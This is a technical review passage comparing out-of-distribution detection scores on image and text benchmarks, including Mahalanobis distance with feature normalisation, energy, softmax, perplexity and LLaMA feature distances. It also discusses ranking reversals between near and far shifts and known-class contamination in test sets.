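Changing how the classifier trains can produce larger reversals than changing the score. Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, set their own method beside earlier ones on OpenOOD. RankOOD teaches a network to put the classes in a fixed order for each predicted class, and flags inputs that break the order. These are average AUROCs over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200:

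| Method | Changes training? | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 83.88% | 86.21% |
| GEN | No | 84.40% | 87.46% |
| Nearest neighbour | No | 84.13% | 89.51% |
| RankOOD | Yes | 85.39% | 89.65% |
| LogitNorm | Yes | 84.49% | 90.44% |
| G-ODIN | Yes | 81.18% | 91.17% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes, with outlier images | 89.32% | 88.81% |

GEN is a 2023 refinement of softmax. LogitNorm scales the logits to a fixed length during training, and G-ODIN replaces each logit with a ratio of two learned quantities. Outlier exposure has the best near average by almost 4 points but a middling far average, while G-ODIN ranks last on near data and first on far data. On CIFAR-100 alone, outlier exposure leads G-ODIN by 11 points on near data and trails it by 4 on far data.

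Zhang and colleagues attribute outlier exposure's success on near images to its training images, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets. That success is therefore a poor guide to how the method would handle unfamiliar near images. RankOOD's small advantage also calls for some caution, because Denipitiyage and colleagues trained their networks for 300 to 500 passes through the data, compared with 100 for OpenOOD's standard CIFAR and ImageNet-200 networks.

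Stronger data augmentation can improve near detection more than far detection. With AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, ASH's near AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best in the benchmark, while its far AUROC rose by only 0.3 points. On ImageNet-200, another augmentation method, RegMixup, increased softmax's lead over ASH on near data from one point to 4.8 points, while ASH stayed ahead on far data.

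*A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four ways of training a ResNet-18 on the same benchmark. Ordinary classification training was the most consistent across near and far data. Triplet training, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away, did slightly better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it was 4 points behind on near data and level on far data. Its accuracy on known classes there was 69%, against 77% for ordinary training.

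The triplet networks used nearest-neighbour distance as their novelty score, while the ordinary networks used the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Genç and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore changed the training objective and the score together. The triplet networks' poorer detection of near shifts on CIFAR-100 may come from their weaker classification, the distance score or both. Separating these causes would require testing each score on each network.

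## Forty-four ImageNet models and the effect of feature length

Müller and Hein wanted to know why Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and fails on others that classify equally well. They ran each of 16 novelty scores on each of 44 publicly available ImageNet networks, with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%, using the five novel datasets from OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark.

One of the failures is also a clear ranking reversal. SwinV2-B is a vision transformer with 87.1% accuracy, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its miss rates at 5% false alarms are:

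| Novel dataset | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 63.8% | 47.8% | 81.4% |
| NINCO (near) | 48.2% | 38.3% | 58.2% |
| Textures (far) | 51.7% | 50.9% | 41.5% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 32.5% | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 21.1% | 13.9% | 3.5% |

Energy misses fewer images than Mahalanobis distance on both near datasets but more on all three far ones. Energy is ahead by almost 34 points on SSB-hard, while Mahalanobis distance misses a quarter as many images as energy on iNaturalist.

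### Why short feature vectors pass as familiar

Mahalanobis distance assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share one covariance matrix. In many dimensions, these assumptions leave little room for feature vectors of the same class to differ in length. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $v_i$ and $m_i$ is the component of the class mean in that direction, then

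$$\text{mean of } \lVert h\rVert^2 = \sum_i (\lambda_i + m_i^2) \qquad \text{variance of } \lVert h\rVert^2 = \sum_i (2\lambda_i^2 + 4m_i^2\lambda_i)$$

SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If each had a variance of 1 and the class mean were zero, the squared length would average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, so the length would vary by only about 2%. Real features have unequal variances, which allows more variation. Müller and Hein therefore drew random samples from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B and found the lengths still varied little. The lengths of the real training features varied far more, both between classes and within them.

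A single covariance matrix can't fit classes with such different variances well. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance departs from the shared one and found a mean squared relative deviation of 0.26. In a typical direction, a class's variance therefore differed from the shared variance by about half. Images with longer feature vectors got higher novelty scores, whether they were known or novel.

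To test the effect of length directly, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the novel NINCO images by a constant and left those of the known images unchanged. The detector caught every novel image when they doubled the vectors and missed every one when they halved them. It also missed them all when the constant was zero, which gives every novel image the zero vector.

The algebra shows how an empty vector can pass as familiar. Scaling $h$ by $\alpha$ changes its distance to the mean of class $c$ to

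$$\alpha^2\,h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h \;-\; 2\alpha\,h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

In an invented example, $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ is 1,500, $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ is 150 and $\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ is 200. With $h$ at full length, the distance is $1{,}500 - 300 + 200 = 1{,}400$. At half length it is $375 - 150 + 200 = 425$, and at zero length it is 200.

Known inputs have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their own class mean, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. With Gaussian features, the threshold for 5% false alarms would be about 1,100, so the detector would flag the input at full length and accept it at half length. The empty vector is about 14 standard deviations from the class mean ($\sqrt{200}$), but it scores lower than almost any real member of the class, because real members differ from the mean a little in each of the 1,024 directions. The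 detector accepts the empty vector because it flags only distances that are too large.

Feature length matters most when the other evidence of novelty is weak, which probably explains why detection suffers more on the near datasets. A plant from iNaturalist differs so much from the known classes that its distance is large at almost any feature length. An image from SSB-hard differs less, so ordinary variation in length can hide the difference, much as the uninformative directions did in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

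### Dividing by the length

Müller and Hein's repair, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector $h$ by its length $\lVert h\rVert$ before computing the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each new input's feature vector. It needs no retraining, novel data or tuning. Nearest-neighbour distance already uses this step.

On SwinV2-B, normalisation lowered the miss rate of Mahalanobis distance on all five datasets, including from 81.4% to 62.0% on SSB-hard, from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO and from 3.5% to 1.6% on iNaturalist. Of the two near datasets, it removed the reversal on NINCO, where Mahalanobis distance now beats energy by 7 points, but only narrowed it on SSB-hard, where Mahalanobis distance still trails by 14.

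Normalisation also made the class variances more alike, with the mean squared deviation falling from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms became more evenly spread. The known test images that the detector wrongly flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards. If false alarms were spread evenly, they would reach just over 900 classes, so some classes still receive more than their share.

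Averaged over all 44 networks, the miss rates are:

| Score | All five datasets | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Without normalisation, the relative version does better than the plain one on near data and slightly worse on far data, as Ren and colleagues' explanation predicts. With normalisation, which makes the feature lengths equal, the relative version loses its advantage on near data and trails by 6 points on far data, so subtracting the background distance no longer helps on average.

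In 15 of the 44 networks, energy has the lower miss rate on near data and plain Mahalanobis distance has the lower miss rate on far data. Most of these reversals don't show up in the averages. After normalisation, the pattern remains in only 3 networks, including SwinV2-B. In the other 41, normalised Mahalanobis distance beats energy on both near and far data.

Normalisation helps most when training ignores feature length. Supervised contrastive training compares feature vectors only by direction, and plain Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5% of novel images on a ResNet-50 trained this way. Normalisation lowered the miss rate to 44.5%. On two contrastive networks for CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 59% and 64% to almost 97%.

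### Where normalisation does not help

Three networks had a higher average miss rate after normalisation. Two are vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Plain Mahalanobis distance already worked very well on these two, with miss rates of 25.7% on the base-size network and 21.0% on the large one. Normalisation raised these to 28.3% and 23.9%.

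The base-size augreg network has features that fit the Gaussian assumptions well. Their lengths vary little and don't correlate with the novelty score, and the class variances deviate by only 0.05, with or without normalisation. Another network, augreg2, was fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with a different learning rate and augmentation. It classifies slightly better, but plain Mahalanobis distance misses 54.2% of novel images on it, twice as many as on augreg. Fine-tuning alone can therefore determine whether Mahalanobis distance works. Müller and Hein don't know why augreg produces such regular features.

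In the third exception, a ResNet-50, normalisation lowered the miss rate from 75.5% to 65.4% on near data but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on far data. A ResNet-101 shows the same pattern, with the miss rate falling from 73.1% to 58.7% on near data and rising from 27.7% to 33.4% on far data. In these networks, feature length seems to carry some information about far shifts that normalisation removes. Choosing between the plain and normalised versions can therefore bring back the trade-off that normalisation was supposed to remove.

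This ResNet-50 also helps to explain why OpenOOD found Mahalanobis distance so weak. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 has the same architecture and the same 1,000 classes, but an accuracy of 76% instead of 80.9%, so its training must have differed. These are average AUROCs over the same five novel datasets:

| Network | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD's ResNet-50 | 84.3% | 66.7% |
| Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 86.5% |

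Energy does even worse than maximum logit on the more accurate network, missing 95.9% of novel images when random guessing would miss 95%. Small differences between the two teams' implementations might contribute, but the ranking changes by more than 30 points.

### Known objects in novel test sets

The reversal that remains on SSB-hard depends on a dataset with a serious flaw. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) searched 400 random images from each of 12 ImageNet novelty-detection test sets for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They found such objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they could judge. The figure was 59.5% for Places, one of the far datasets in the ASH experiments, and 20% to 26% for two versions of Textures. Only iNaturalist (2.5%) and OpenImage-O (4.9%) were nearly clean.

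Some of the categories themselves overlap. Places has a class for hayfields and SSB includes rainbow lorikeets, although hay and lorikeets are ImageNet classes. In other cases, the picture happens to include an object from a known class. Photographs in the "striped" class of Textures often show zebras, and pictures of table knives may include a plate.

Such images can penalise a better network. In one example, a vision transformer confidently recognised the pole beside an empty desert road, and the benchmark counted this as a missed novel input. A ResNet-50 recognised nothing in the picture, and the benchmark counted its low confidence as a success.

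If a share $p$ of a test set contains known objects, the measured miss rate is

$$\text{measured miss rate} = p\,a + (1-p)\,m$$

where $a$ is the share of those images that the detector accepts and $m$ is the miss rate on images that are really novel. For SSB-hard, $p$ is about 0.416. A detector that accepted 95% of the known objects and caught every novel image would still appear to miss $0.416 \times 0.95 \approx 40\%$. Energy's 47.8% on SwinV2-B is not far above that.

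The same formula gives a rough test of whether contamination explains the reversal. Plain Mahalanobis distance trails energy by 33.6 points on SSB-hard. For the two scores to be equally good on the truly novel images, Mahalanobis distance would have to accept known objects 81 points more often than energy does ($33.6/0.416$). This is hardly possible, so at least some of its deficit must be real. The normalised version trails by 14.2 points, so it would have to accept known objects 34 points more often than energy does. This difference is large, but contamination could account for a good part of the gap.

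Contamination also seems to hurt Mahalanobis distance more than softmax. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing known objects from Species, a dataset of plants, animals and fungi, the miss rate of a vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with softmax and 33.2 with Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points.

To avoid the problem, they built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species and the rest from collections of food, scenes, household objects and other pictures. They checked every image themselves and discarded any that showed a known object, even a partly hidden one, and any they were unsure about. To help them remember the 1,000 known classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image. This may have made them more likely to notice the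 objects that such networks recognise.

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes to be varied and difficult, so they are not a random sample of the inputs a detector might receive. But the dataset is clean, and plain Mahalanobis distance still trails energy by almost 20 points on it with SwinV2-B, so contamination cannot have caused the reversal.

### Networks that trained on the near classes

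SSB-hard also shares a problem with ImageNet-OOD: SwinV2-B and other networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k have already learned many of its supposedly new classes.

The reversals do correlate with pre-training. Energy wins on near data and plain Mahalanobis distance wins on far data in 15 networks, all of which are among the 23 that Müller and Hein label as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k or a 12,000-class subset of it. The reversal appears in 11 of the 23 when NINCO is the only near dataset, and in 16 when SSB-hard is the only one.

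Pre-training helps Energy on far data as well, so its familiarity with the near classes is not the obvious reason. Ten of the pre-trained networks have a counterpart with the same architecture but no such pre-training. This table shows how many points pre-training lowered the miss rate on average. The second column divides the SSB-hard figure by 0.584, the share of images that are really novel. This assumes that the networks accept contaminated images equally often with and without pre-training.

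| Score | SSB-hard | SSB-hard, adjusted | NINCO | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.8 | 46 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.4 | 16 | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 11.2 | 19 | 19.1 | 14.7 |

Before the adjustment, every score improved least on SSB-hard, which suggests that the network's having seen that dataset's classes gave no special advantage. After the adjustment, the two Mahalanobis scores improved about as much on SSB-hard as on NINCO, while energy improved 15 points more on SSB-hard. So energy probably benefits when the network has seen the classes, and its lead on SSB-hard exaggerates how well it would do on classes new to the network. However, the adjustment is crude, and the paired networks may differ in more than pre-training.

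NINCO is a better, though imperfect, test of detectors on new classes. More than half of its classes come from the Species collection, which deliberately excludes species found in ImageNet-21k. On NINCO, energy beats normalised Mahalanobis distance in only one of the 44 networks, the contrastive ResNet-50.

The reversal is linked with pre-training mostly because energy loses on both near and far images in networks without it, so the ranking can't reverse between them. On a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, energy missed 89.0% of near images and 92.2% of far ones without the pre-training, and 46.1% and 36.1% with it.

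### Blank images and other extreme shifts

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors with 17 "unit tests", sets of synthetic images such as plain colours and noise. A real system might receive similar images when a camera fails. Many detectors struggled to reject these images, especially some of those that did well on natural photographs.

Müller and Hein counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of its images:

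| Network | Mahalanobis: tests failed | Normalised: tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 of 17 | 0 |
| SwinV2 | 10 of 17 | 0 |
| ViT pre-trained with CLIP | 14 of 17 | 0 |

On SwinV2-B, plain Mahalanobis distance missed only 3.5% of iNaturalist but failed more than half of these tests. A black image has almost no variation, so it tends to produce weak activations and a short feature vector, which the detector accepts. Normalisation gives all vectors the same length, and the detector can then recognise the black image by its vector's unusual direction. NINCO photographs, however, often have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. A detector that relied on novel inputs having short feature vectors would therefore work on many blank images but not on these photographs.

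Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, added an "extreme" group to the near and far groups of several benchmarks. For CIFAR networks, it consists of industrial inspection photographs and microscope images of tissue. Their own detector, PRISM, works as follows:

1. Average the activations at several depths of the network into one vector per layer.
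2. Scale each vector to unit length and join them together.
3. Find the 512 main directions in which the training data vary.
4. Multiply the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of whatever lies outside them.

The table shows average AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. FeatNorm uses only the length of the features at one selected stage of the network.

| Score | Near | Far | Extreme |
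|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 80.3% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Energy | 81.1% | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.8% | 69.5% | 63.2% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 74.1% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| FeatNorm | 47.8% | 80.9% | 92.0% |
| PRISM | 74.1% | 88.5% | 97.2% |

More distant data are not always easier to detect. Softmax does slightly worse as the data get further away, and plain Mahalanobis distance does worse on extreme data than on far data. Averages also hide differences within the extreme group, where normalised Mahalanobis distance beats energy by 5 points on the industrial photographs but trails it by 1 point on the tissue images.

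On this network, normalisation makes Mahalanobis distance and energy rank differently on near and far data. Without it, Mahalanobis distance did worse than energy on all eight datasets. Normalisation raised its AUROC by about 15 points on near data and 14 on far data, which put it ahead of energy on far data but not on near data. Müller and Hein's results for large pre-trained networks therefore don't hold for a small network trained from scratch.

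PRISM has the highest average over the three groups, but it trails softmax by 6 points on near data. Earlier layers keep details of texture and colour, which help separate a tissue sample from an ordinary photograph but are less useful for telling a new kind of animal from a known one. The same weakness appears on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, where PRISM's AUROC on SSB-hard is 68.8%, against 75.5% for relative Mahalanobis distance.

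FeatNorm has the widest spread, from slightly below chance on near data to 92.0% on extreme data. Feature length can therefore be a useful sign of novelty at one stage of a network even though it interferes with Mahalanobis distance at another. PRISM removes length by scaling features to unit length. Without this step, its average AUROC over the large natural, medical and industrial benchmarks fell from 93.5% to 87.9%.

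## Text: new topics against new classes

A change of class is easier to separate from a change of style in text datasets than in image datasets, because many text datasets share a task but differ in setting. For example, film reviews and business reviews can both be sorted into positive and negative. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared two novelty scores, the estimated probability of the text and the classifier's confidence, on 14 pairs of English datasets. Text probability usually did better when the setting changed, and classifier confidence did better when the classes changed.

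The features of a text are either semantic, meaning they depend on the label, or background, meaning they do not. In a film review, "superb" is a semantic feature and "director" is a background feature. A background shift is therefore the text version of covariate shift.

### Confidence and perplexity

The confidence score is maximum softmax probability, computed with RoBERTa, a pre-trained text network that Arora and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier. The other score, perplexity, comes from GPT-2, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the same texts. A language model goes through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token $x_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

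$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from 25 equally likely tokens.

Suppose a classifier has learned to sort newspaper reports into sport and politics, and two novel sentences arrive. All the numbers here are invented:

| Sentence | What is new | Token probabilities | Perplexity | Maximum softmax |
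|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keeper had nooo chance lol" | Style | 0.01, 0.2, 0.0001, 0.1, 0.0005 | 158 | 0.98 |
| "The bakery opened on Monday" | Class | 0.1, 0.001, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 25 | 0.60 |

The first five probabilities multiply to $10^{-11}$, which gives a perplexity of $10^{11/5} \approx 158$. If ordinary reports rarely have a perplexity above 60 or a softmax confidence below 0.85, perplexity flags only the message about the goalkeeper, and softmax confidence flags only the one about the bakery.

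If the semantic features $x_s$ and background features are independent, and the background is the same for every label, the background cancels out of the classifier's probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x_s \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

A background shift therefore can't change an ideal classifier's confidence. Perplexity depends on everything in the text, so ordinary variation in the background can hide a change of class, much as the uninformative dimensions did in the simulation of Mahalanobis distance.

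Real text doesn't divide neatly into background and class features. When Arora and colleagues used larger models, softmax scores detected a background shift about as well as perplexity did, perhaps because the larger classifier also represents some of the background.

### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Two of the pairs introduce new classes and twelve change the background. These are the AUROCs for six of them:

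| Known against novel | Change | Perplexity | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes against 36 others | Classes | 60.2% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia (Wikipedia), 4 classes against 10 others | Classes | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) against Yelp (business reviews) | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) against Yelp | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| SNLI against MNLI | Background | 96.7% | 75.6% |
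| MNLI against RTE | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The last two rows use inference datasets, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity leads on 11 of the 12 background pairs and averages 87.9%, against 67.4% for softmax. The exception is MNLI against RTE. MNLI covers many genres, so less text may have high perplexity under a language model trained on it.

The evidence for the other half of the reversal is thinner, since it consists of two pairs. Arora and colleagues also split the news classes by frequency alone. That dataset has near-duplicate classes such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", so some of the "new" classes may not be new. The two scores also come from different networks, so the experiment compares two whole systems and does not show a ranking reversal on a single network.

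The classifier trained on SST-2 gets 94.4% of Yelp reviews right, slightly more than the 93.8% it gets right on SST-2 itself, so there is no reason to expect it to be less confident on Yelp. Across the 12 background pairs, the classifier's loss of accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.83 with softmax's AUROC but only 0.20 with perplexity's. These correlations are rough because the pairs share training sets, but they suggest that softmax mostly detects the background shifts that cause mistakes, while perplexity detects many that don't.

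### Texts written to expose weaknesses

Arora and colleagues also tested both scores on eight challenge datasets, which other researchers had built to make classifiers fail. Here are five of them:

| Challenge | Change | Perplexity | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited slightly to reverse the verdict | Semantic | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Template sentences with many shared words (HANS) | Background | 98.3% | 55.0% |
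| "and true is true" added five times | Background | 19.6% | 51.6% |
| Sentence pairs that differ by an antonym | Semantic | 4.5% | 55.3% |
| Numerical reasoning | Semantic | 27.5% | 75.8% |

Softmax scores at most 75.8% on the eight challenge sets. Many of these sets are built around a shortcut that the classifier learned in training, such as treating shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The cue for the shortcut is still present in the challenge text, so the classifier stays confident even though the shortcut now gives the wrong answer.

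Perplexity's AUROC of 4.5% on the antonym pairs means that it rates them as more familiar than real known text about 95% of the time. Repetition is the likely cause, because repeated words are easy for a language model to predict. For example, if a 20-token text has a perplexity of 40, adding 20 repetitive tokens with a perplexity of 2 lowers the perplexity of the whole text to $\sqrt{40 \times 2} \approx 9$. Someone could therefore get a strange text past such a detector by padding it with repetition.

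Softmax beats perplexity on seven of the eight sets, including four of the five background shifts. So the rule of using perplexity for background shifts and confidence for new classes works for changes of genre but fails for small or repetitive edits.

### Why this is a different division from near and far

Near and far describe how much an input differs from the training data, while background and class describe what differs. The two divisions fit together roughly like this:

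| | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Same source** | Ordinary inputs and small edits | Near shift, such as new sections of the same news site |
| **Different source** | Background shift, such as film reviews against business reviews | Far shift, such as newsgroup posts against film reviews |

A shift to new classes from the same source as the training data is both near and semantic, so softmax's lead over perplexity on the news and DBPedia pairs is evidence about near shifts.

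A far shift usually changes both background and class, so Arora and colleagues' results on background shifts don't carry over to it directly. They left out pairs in which the novel text belongs to another task, such as inference sentences sent to a sentiment classifier, because users usually know what a system is for. Most later work on text calls such pairs far shifts. Perplexity should do well on them because the background changes a lot, but softmax is more likely to do well on them than on a pure background shift because the classes also change.

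### Before and after fine-tuning

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared feature distances with logit-based scores on RoBERTa. For the near shift they split a news dataset into known and novel classes and kept similar classes on the same side. For far shifts they trained on 20 Newsgroups, a set of posts sorted by topic, and tested on seven other datasets. They ran the feature-distance scores both on the original pre-trained network and after fine-tuning. These are AUROCs for the near shift, one of the far shifts and a background shift:

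| Score | Near: new news classes | Far: newsgroups against RTE | Background: IMDB against SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, before fine-tuning | 81.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, before fine-tuning | 55.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Maximum softmax, fine-tuned | 84.4% | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 86.6% | 85.3% | 79.4% |
| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 92.4% | 92.2% | 86.5% |
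| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 88.7% | 94.5% | 89.3% |

(The fine-tuned figures are those after ten passes through the data. They come from the detailed results, because the main comparison prints identical near-shift figures for two kinds of fine-tuning, probably by mistake.)

After fine-tuning, both feature-distance scores beat both logit-based scores in every column. Nearest neighbour leads Mahalanobis distance by 3.7 points on the near shift, but Mahalanobis distance leads on the far pair shown and on the other six. The near and far tests used networks trained on different known datasets, so the kind of shift may not be the only cause of this reversal. Nearest neighbour's lead on the near shift also depends on the metric. At 5% false alarms, it misses 48.9% of the new news classes, while Mahalanobis distance misses 47.9%. On the far pair, nearest neighbour misses 41.0% and Mahalanobis distance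 misses 28.5%.

Fine-tuning makes near shifts easier to detect and far shifts harder. Before fine-tuning, the network separates newsgroup posts from RTE perfectly, and afterwards it separates them less well. On the near shift, fine-tuning raises the performance of Mahalanobis distance from barely above chance to 88.7%. Uppaal and colleagues attribute these opposite effects to how the network arranges its features. Before fine-tuning, it places all the news texts in one tight cluster, with an average angle of about 3 degrees between class means. Another kind of text falls outside the cluster, but a new class of news falls inside it. Fine-tuning spreads the class means to almost 90 degrees apart, which makes new classes easier to detect but leaves room between the clusters where far inputs can land.

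This layout probably also explains the 55.0%. When the class means nearly coincide, Mahalanobis distance is almost the same as the marginal distance, which ignores class labels. The marginal distance was also close to chance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

The original network can't replace the fine-tuned one, because it has no trained classifier. A classifier added on top of its frozen features reached about 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. A system could run both networks and use the original only to detect far inputs, though this would take more computation.

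### Large language models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) extended the test to LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. (They are not the team that introduced the energy score.) LLaMA classifies by writing out the name of a class, so they computed softmax and energy from the probabilities and logits of each class name's first token. They used the vector at the last token of the input as features.

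The far tests use SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups as known data and other datasets as novel data. The near tests use CLINC's banking and travel requests, with half the intents in each domain known and half novel. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of test, averaged over its two training sets. Cosine distance compares only the directions of feature vectors.

| Score | 7B, not fine-tuned: near | 7B, not fine-tuned: far | 65B, not fine-tuned: near | 65B, not fine-tuned: far | 7B, fine-tuned: near | 7B, fine-tuned: far |
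|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 65.2% | 67.3% | 78.1% | 69.6% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Energy | 68.0% | 47.0% | 79.1% | 52.6% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 89.6% | 99.4% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.4% |
| Cosine distance | 88.9% | 99.4% | 96.6% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 99.3% |

The feature-distance scores beat the logit-based scores on both near and far data. Fine-tuning shrinks their lead to about 3 points by improving the logit-based scores, which do badly before fine-tuning because LLaMA often fails to produce the class names. Unlike RoBERTa, LLaMA still detects far data almost perfectly after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning the model to write the label, and found that adding an ordinary classification layer instead made detection worse.

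Mahalanobis and cosine distance differ by about a point or less here, but the gap is much larger when labelled data are scarce. With one example per class, there is no within-class variation from which to estimate a covariance, and Mahalanobis distance scores exactly 50% on all four training sets, while cosine distance still scores between 90.5% and 99.1%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to the wide spread of LLaMA's features. Two random sentences have an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 in LLaMA and more than 0.99 in RoBERTa. The wider spread in LLaMA may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because cosine distance still reached 99.8% on the original RoBERTa with 20 Newsgroups as the known data. Even when every cosine is close to 1, small differences between them can rank inputs correctly.

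These models date from 2023. A search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that use current language models and rank novelty scores separately on near and far text. The closest is *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which divides novel texts into four levels, from held-out classes in the same category to gibberish, but it compares automated toolkits for building classifiers, not novelty scores. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested anomaly detectors on features from LLaMA-3, Mistral and OpenAI models, and grouped its datasets by domain, such as news and social media. *TAD-Bench* (2025) similarly covers spam, fake news and offensive language. A spam message can be near to or far from ordinary messages, so neither grouping separates near shifts from far ones.

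*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides some newer support for perplexity as a measure of familiarity. It reports that, for the open model OLMo, a statement's perplexity correlates strongly with how often its word sequences occur in the training text.

### Summaries, translations and declining to answer

A model that summarises or translates has no classes to measure distance from. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, adapted relative Mahalanobis distance to such models. They represented each text by the average of its tokens' final-layer vectors, and replaced the class Gaussians with a single Gaussian fitted to the training texts. They fitted the background Gaussian to a broad collection of web text instead of the training data, so it serves as a rough sample of novel text, which plain Mahalanobis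 distance lacks. They computed separate scores for input and output texts, and also trained a linear classifier to tell the training texts from the web texts.

Their summariser learned from BBC articles. The near datasets are articles from other news publishers, and the far ones are Reddit stories, forum threads and chats. The average AUROCs are:

| Score | Input: near | Input: far | Output: near | Output: far |
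|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | – | 54.5% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.5% | 98.2% | 93.9% | 98.1% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 87.9% | 99.8% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Linear classifier | 97.8% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The detectors rank in the same order on near and far data. The relative version beats the plain one by a small margin on far data and by a much larger margin on near data, as expected from its design.

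Perplexity comes last, but Arora and colleagues tested a different score, which measured how predictable the incoming text was. In a summariser, perplexity is based on the probability the model assigns to its own summary, so it is similar to maximum softmax. A model can assign high probability to a useless summary. Given articles from CNN, this one sometimes produced only "All images are copyrighted".

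Ren and colleagues didn't sort their nine test sets for English-to-French translation into near and far. The relative version beats the plain one on eight of them, by 79.8% to 53.4% on one set of news and by 96.9% to 90.0% on film and television subtitles. The exception is legal text, where the relative version scores 38.9%, which means it rates the novel text as more familiar than the known text. Legal text shares many words with the training data, and the model translates it well, so a user who only wants good translations would be glad for the detector to accept it.

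That user needs a score that predicts quality. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 400 summaries from the BBC set and three others, and measured how well each score ranked them. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis (output) | 0.053 | 0.385 |
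| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

On familiar articles, relative Mahalanobis distance is almost uncorrelated with summary quality. When novel articles are included, it predicts quality better than perplexity does when each is used alone, because the summariser does worse on the novel articles. Perplexity's correlation with quality weakens as the text becomes less familiar, falling to 0.068 on chats.

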